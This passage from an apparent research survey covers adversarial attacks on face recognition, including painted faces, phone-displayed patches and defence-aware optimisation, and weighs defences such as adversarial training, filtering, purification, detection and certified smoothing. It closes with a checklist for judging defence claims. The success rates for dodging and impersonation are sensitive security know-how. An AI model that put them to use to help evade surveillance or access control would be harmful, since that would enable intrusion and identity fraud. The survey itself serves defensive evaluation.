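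The researchers note that their photographs were easy to recognize because they took all the pictures of each person on one day, in high quality and consistent light. The paint often moved the similarity score towards the threshold but not past it. They therefore suggest that the attack would work better against a strict threshold or in a very large gallery.

As a sign of this, Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention that several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while their faces were painted, but they give no count and no comparison with the random pattern. Face ID also uses infrared images, in which the optimized colours may look quite different. The researchers say that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity.

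### A patch on a phone screen

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the patch on a smartphone held near the mouth, which avoids printing errors and lets the attacker change the pattern immediately. They computed each patch from the attacker's photograph using three networks, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and tested it on a commercial identification camera without knowing how the camera worked. An attack succeeded if the camera did not correctly name the attacker.

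Five volunteers tried five patches per method, five times each, which makes 125 trials per method.

| Patch shown on the phone | Success against the camera |
|---|---|
| Sibling Attack | 24% |
| FaceOff | 24% |
| Adversarial Mask | 28% |
| New method without smoothing | 48% |
| New method with smoothing | 56% |

The new patches did about twice as well as the older ones. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a screen makes smoothing unnecessary, but the smoothed version did 8 points better here. That gap is within sampling error, particularly with only five people, so the test does not show whether smoothing helps.

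The researchers report that the camera still detected people correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but they give no numbers for this control. The older patches are a partial substitute because they hid the same area and succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, so concealment alone is unlikely to explain the 48% and 56%. The researchers did not test defences built into commercial products.

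### What the tests establish about doors and surveillance cameras

Tong and colleagues tested simulated glasses and masks digitally, and Lyu and colleagues did the same with makeup. Such tests are useful for comparing patterns, but the results for painted faces show that they cannot predict how often an attack will work on real people.

Photographing a screen is a cheaper compromise. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) displayed pictures of 50 people on a laptop and recaptured them with a phone. Each image passed through a real lens and sensor, and other laboratories can easily repeat the test. But a flat picture cannot show how a patch bends or how it looks when its wearer turns.

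At a door, the person usually stands close to the camera and faces it, much as in the tests with printed glasses. The main threat is impersonation, because an intruder who only avoids being recognized stays outside. Those tests show that impersonation can work with real people, but they used classifiers with a small set of known identities. The tests on phones and access control systems by Yang, Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about verification.

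An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 16%, an attacker allowed five attempts would succeed at least once 58% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a pattern that fails once against a particular target is likely to fail again.

Many door systems use near-infrared cameras, which Cohen and Sharif examine in *Accessorize in the Dark*. A pattern that works in visible light needs to be tested separately on these cameras.

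A surveillance camera records many frames of each passer-by, and the attacker has to avoid recognition in nearly all of them, so the success rate per frame can be misleading. In the corridor test, the system recognized people wearing the printed woman's face in only 28% of frames but still identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers. ArcFace correctly identified GaP's wearers in a similar share of frames, 28% to 37%. A system that combined frames might therefore still identify most of them, although a threshold would remove some of the correct matches.

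## How defences are tested and how well they hold

Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish adversarial training, which changes the network, from methods that process the input image. These methods include detecting altered images, filtering every image, and purifying only the images that a detector flags. The last method spares most genuine users the errors that processing can cause.

Many defences look better in their first test than in later ones, usually because the attacker in the first test did not know about the defence or used only the kind of attack it was built to stop.

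### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from photographs that an attack has altered. Yang and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training photograph of person $y_i$, $\eta_i$ is the change to its pixels, $\omega$ is the set of network parameters, and $W$ is the set of class centres. The training loss $L$ can be plain softmax or a margin-based loss. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the change within the budget that most increases the current network's loss on that photograph. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered photographs. The two steps alternate, so the network always trains against attacks on its latest version.

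Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Yang and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack similar to BIM, using nine steps and a budget of 8 levels out of 255. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training batch takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

The table compares some of their defended and undefended models on LFW. The last three columns give the median change, in pixel levels, that an attack with full access to the model needed to succeed.

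| Model | Accuracy without attack | Dodging, l-infinity (BIM) | Impersonation, l-infinity (BIM) | Dodging, l2 (C&W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, undefended | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training, CosFace | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 |
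| Adversarial training, ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |

With the ArcFace loss, adversarial training raised the change needed for dodging from 1.72 to 9.89 levels. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 87.7%, or from 18 errors to about 740 on the 6,000 pairs. The softmax version lost less accuracy and was slightly harder to dodge. Yang and colleagues trained the defended networks on CASIA-WebFace, which is much smaller than MS-Celeb-1M, so more data might reduce the drop in accuracy.

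The protection was also weaker against other kinds of change. Under the l2 norm, which the training did not use, the change needed to dodge ArcFace was only slightly more than twice as large. Kang and colleagues tested ten defended models, some of them adversarially trained, on everyday disturbances such as noise and snow, and found limited gains.

### Training against adversarial rectangles

Training a network on faint pixel changes prepares it poorly for attacks that use printed glasses. A method called DOA therefore trains the network on faces partly covered by an adversarial rectangle. According to Tong and colleagues, DOA uses a quick heuristic to choose the rectangle's position from a set of candidates, then optimizes the colours inside it to cause an error. The network trains on the covered face with the correct label. DOA's developers reported that it improved the robustness of a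 VGGFace classifier against adversarial glasses by 80%.

Tong and colleagues retrained all five of FACESEC's 100-person classifiers with DOA and attacked them with glasses, stickers and coloured face masks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five, including VGGFace, although VGGFace recognized more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers. For FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers were much more effective than masks afterwards.

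It is unclear why the two networks ended up with opposite weaknesses. A test with glasses alone would have made DOA look effective on VGGFace and disappointing on FaceNet. The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how the retraining affected accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Training against edited faces

A newer defence targets semantic attacks, which use an image generator to make a face look slightly older, turn the head or change the lighting. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first built a fast attack of this kind, BoundStyle. It finds the internal code from which the generator StyleGAN3 reproduces a photograph, then changes that code, within a limit $\beta$, to make the resulting image less similar to the person's enrolled photograph. It takes about 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion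 model.

StyleAT trains the network on a weighted sum of three triplet losses:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{edited}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{edited+noise}}$$

The weights on the three losses add up to 1. The first loss uses unaltered photographs and preserves ordinary accuracy. The second uses faces edited by a three-step version of BoundStyle, and the third uses those edited faces with faint adversarial noise added. A triplet loss compares embeddings directly, so this version of adversarial training needs no class labels in its attack.

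The table gives the share of same-person pairs that a ResNet accepted at a false match rate of 1%. The attacker had full access to each defended network. The rows for both attacks show results at the largest budget tested.

| Photographs and attack | Undefended | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, no attack | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| LFW, BoundStyle | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
| LFW, DiffPrivate | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
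| VGG-Face, no attack | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle | 34.6% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate | 17.4% | 16.1% | 18.1% |

StyleAT helped on LFW, even against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in its training. On VGG-Face it made almost no difference at these budgets, which are extreme enough that people also found the faces much harder to match. With a BoundStyle budget of 2 instead of 3, StyleAT raised acceptance from 70.8% to 84.3% on LFW and from 59.6% to 65.4% on VGG-Face. DOA again helped against one attack but made performance worse against another.

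Unlike the adversarially trained models in RobFR, StyleAT shows no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. It starts from an already trained network and keeps training on unaltered faces, which may explain part of the difference. But the LFW test has only 216 pairs, so the gap between 99.1% and 99.5% is a single pair, and a false match rate of 1% is far higher than a bank would allow. A loss of accuracy at stricter thresholds could easily have gone unnoticed.

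### Filters and purification

Filters are meant to remove the adversarial pattern before the network processes the image, and using them requires no retraining. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, tested four filters on a FaceNet-type network, using PGD with a budget of about 1.3 levels. The last two columns show the errors on unaltered photographs.

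| Filter | Attack success | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 40.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Fewer colour levels | 47.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Median filter | 49.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The first row shows no errors because Mahmoudifar used only pairs that the unfiltered system had classified correctly. Each error rate was measured on 200 pairs, so 1% is two errors. The filters clearly weakened the attack, but the attacker did not take the filters into account when computing it.

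Diffusion purification is a more elaborate filter. In DiffPure, the best-known version, the software adds random noise to the image to mask the adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it as the standard diffusion-based defence for images.

Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who did not know about it. DiffPure raised the share of same-person pairs accepted by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. This is likely because purification can remove the faint pixel noise that DiffPrivate adds to its visible edits. BoundStyle's edits look like a natural face, so they leave the diffusion model little to remove.

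Developers of privacy tools already plan for purification. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) presents a way to alter photographs so that this defence is less effective.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Let $t$ be a filter or purifier, which may make random choices. An attacker who ignores it maximizes the distance for $x'$, although the network receives $t(x')$. For dodging, an attacker who knows about the filter solves a different problem:

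$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[D(t(x'),r)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The attacker now computes the gradient through the filter and averages it over the random choices. Some filters round pixel values, which leaves no useful gradient. For these, the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or use a decision-only attack, which needs no gradient.

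On a second network, RepVGG, StyleAT helped much less when the attacker computed the images on the defended network. With DiffPrivate at its largest budget on LFW, the undefended network accepted 38.0% of same-person pairs. The defended network accepted 88.9% when the attacker had used the undefended network to compute the images and 50.0% when the attacker had used the defended one, so the gain fell from 51 percentage points to 12. The best filter reached 69.9% against images computed on the undefended network, but Shapira and colleagues did not repeat that measurement with an attacker who knew about the filter.

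Random resizing and padding may be another overrated defence in RobFR. Attacks needed the same l2 change against it as against adversarially trained ArcFace, 1.86 levels, and it kept accuracy at 99.4%. But under the l-infinity norm, the momentum attack MIM needed a smaller change than BIM for dodging, 4.25 levels compared with 4.56, whereas BIM needed less on every undefended model. Momentum averages gradients over several steps, so this reversal suggests that the defence's random choices made each gradient noisy. An attack that averaged gradients over many random choices at every step would be a fairer test.

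### Detecting altered images

A detector labels each image as genuine or altered before recognition. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing the detection of presentation attacks, defines two error rates:

$$\mathrm{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacks classified as genuine}}{\text{all attacks}}\qquad\mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine images classified as attacks}}{\text{all genuine images}}$$

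The letters stand for attack presentation and bona fide presentation classification error rate. A stricter detector lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

Tremoço and colleagues applied the same two rates to digitally altered images in the detection track of the IJCB 2025 challenge. The table lists all five published entries. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one.

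| Entry | APCER | BPCER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winner, BioLab-0, is a small convolutional network trained to recognize each of the ten training attacks separately and add up their scores. BioLab-1 has almost the same AUC but wrongly flags five times as many genuine images, mostly because its threshold is different. SaeidUCC labelled every image genuine, so it had the best BPCER but missed every attack, which shows why neither error rate means much alone.

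The top detectors had AUCs close to 1 on most gradient attacks and bit changes. The hardest attack to detect was a grid of black lines, which any person would notice. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.773 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. Team-Roma's detector compares several processed versions of each image, including JPEG copies at different quality levels. This method may work better on faint noise than on a coarse grid.

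Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 photographs a day, ten of them altered. At BioLab-0's error rates, the detector would catch practically all ten and also flag about 347 genuine customers. Team-Roma's detector would catch about nine and flag 43 genuine customers.

Shapira and colleagues add that many photographs are edited innocently, with beauty filters. Detecting an edit also doesn't establish whose face the image shows, and an attacker with access to the detector can optimize against it too.

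### The recognizers in the IJCB 2025 challenge

In the challenge's other track, entrants submitted recognition models instead of detectors. The last column combines the two before it into the challenge's robustness score, where 1 is perfect.

| Entry | Clean equal error rate | Equal error rate under attack | Attack success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.11% | 25.93% | 30.84% | 0.512 |
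| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.90% | 34.35% | 35.44% | 0.424 |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.11% | 34.71% | 35.78% | 0.419 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.24% | 49.62% | 52.50% | 0.239 |

The overall score hides large differences between attacks. These are the success rates for each attack:

| Goal and attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | Gradient Ascent-1 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
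| Dodging, bit changes | 81.8% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 30.5% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 21.9% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 47.1% |

The winning system failed most often against the two attacks that use no face recognition model. The grid defeated it in 71% of attempts and the bit changes in 82%, compared with 14% for dodging with SI-FGSM. The gradient attacks were transfer attacks that the organizers did not adapt to the entries, so an attacker with access to Team-Roma's network would probably succeed in far more than 14% of attempts.

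Team-Roma blurred each image and passed it to a FaceNet model. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for the low success of SI-FGSM, but they report no results for the same model without it. The other teams' models were much less accurate to begin with, so Team-Roma's lead may come from the network, the blur or both. The Gradient Ascent entries, which restored each image with a transformer before recognition, did better than Team-Roma against PI-FGSM.

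SaeidUCC was the only team to use adversarial training. Gradient attacks succeeded against its model 41% to 47% of the time, but the model already had an equal error rate of 39% on clean images, so many of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes. The entry therefore provides little evidence about whether adversarial training works.

None of the four represents the best current recognizers. The winner's clean equal error rate was 4.11% on good-quality photographs, while the public FaceNet model in RobFR has an error rate of only 0.8% on LFW pairs. The photographs differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger base model would also change the results under attack.

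### Certified guarantees

The defences so far have only test results behind them, and a better attack can overturn those. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision. For large networks, the usual method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and combines the network's outputs. For a classifier, *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certification does not yet make a model secure, gives the guaranteed l2 radius as

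$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise, with allowance for sampling error.

Face verification has no classes, so it needs a guarantee about embeddings. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove one. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image, and let $S=(1+c)/2$. If an attack changes the image by at most $\epsilon$ in the l2 norm, and $\Phi^{-1}(S)>\epsilon/\sigma$, the smoothed embedding of the altered image keeps a cosine similarity to the clean embedding of at least

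$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

Xia and colleagues applied this to general image encoders such as CLIP, not to face models. The guarantee would be demanding for faces. Suppose an unaltered probe scores 0.65 against the stored photograph, an angle of 49.5 degrees, and the threshold is 0.284, an angle of 73.5 degrees. The guarantee then has to keep an attack from turning the embedding more than 24 degrees, a cosine of 0.91. If the noisy copies keep an average similarity of 0.95, the guaranteed radius is about $0.25\sigma$.

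With very strong noise of 64 levels, that radius is 16 levels in the plain l2 norm. Spread evenly over a 112-by-112 colour crop, this is 0.08 levels per value, a tenth of what C&W needed to dodge the undefended ArcFace model. This example favours the defence, because noise that strong would normally lower the average similarity far below 0.95.

An earlier attempt on face models also produced weak guarantees. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied randomized smoothing to three models to certify them against changes in facial attributes. The models withstood most of the attacks tested, but their certified accuracy was "remarkably low" for changes that preserve identity. The models may still resist attacks on inputs that could not be certified.

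Certification is also slow. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that randomized smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, and the guarantee still has a probability of being wrong, typically kept below 0.1%. An l2 guarantee of this size does not cover glasses, patches or masks, which change the image far more.

### What defences cost in each task

In verification, a defence can make the system reject more genuine users or accept more impostors. In open-set identification, it can make the system miss more enrolled people or raise more false alerts about strangers.

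Most of the recognition measurements above are for verification. Yang and colleagues report pair accuracy, which combines false matches and false non-matches. Mahmoudifar reports the two errors separately, and Shapira and colleagues fix the false match rate and count rejected users. The detectors' BPCER applies to either task. Tong and colleagues tested identification among 100 people but measured only attack success. None of these studies reports missed people and false alerts for a defended open-set search. For closed-set search, Qiu and colleagues found that training on covered faces lowered rank-1 accuracy on uncovered faces by 1.1 points.

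Verification results give some idea of how many errors a search would make. If the errors of RobFR's softmax model after adversarial training are split evenly between false matches and false non-matches, its false match rate is 8.7%. Assuming independent comparisons, searching a gallery of ten people would then produce a false alert for 60% of people who are not enrolled. The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the search would then miss more of the people who are enrolled.

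Much smaller losses of accuracy matter too. Suppose a defence raises the false match rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000. A verification test with 3,000 different-person pairs could not detect this increase, but with a gallery of 1,000 people, false alerts would rise from 1% to 2% of searches.

The errors a detector adds depend on what the operator does with flagged images. In verification, rejecting them raises the false non-match rate, just as undetected faces do. With BioLab-0's BPCER of 3.47% and an FNMR of 1%, about 4.4% of genuine users would fail. On a watchlist camera, ignoring flagged faces also raises the share of missed people. Treating each flagged face as an alert avoids those misses, but a camera that captures 100 people a minute would then raise three or four false alerts a minute from the detector alone.

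Retraining also creates a lot of work when the gallery is large. The new network's embeddings are not comparable with the old ones, so the operator has to recompute every entry from its photograph. If the operator has kept only the embeddings, everyone has to enrol again.

### A checklist for judging a defence claim

1. The attacker knew about the defence and computed the attack through it, averaging over any random choices.
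2. The attack was strong enough to succeed almost every time once its budget was large.
3. The test included attacks that the developers did not use in training, with a separate result for each. At least one was a visible object and one a simple pattern such as a grid.
4. The evaluator ran the same network with and without the defence.
5. The evaluator reset the threshold after adding the defence, and compared both versions at the false match rate the operator intends to use.
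6. The report gives the errors on unaltered photographs, from enough pairs to measure them at that threshold.
7. For a detector, the report gives APCER for each attack type together with BPCER, and estimates the number of false alarms at a realistic share of attacks.
8. For a certified defence, the report states the norm, the guaranteed radius in pixel levels, the computing time per image and whether the guarantee covers the final match decision.
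9. For use in identification, the report gives missed people and false alerts at the intended gallery size, with and without an attack.
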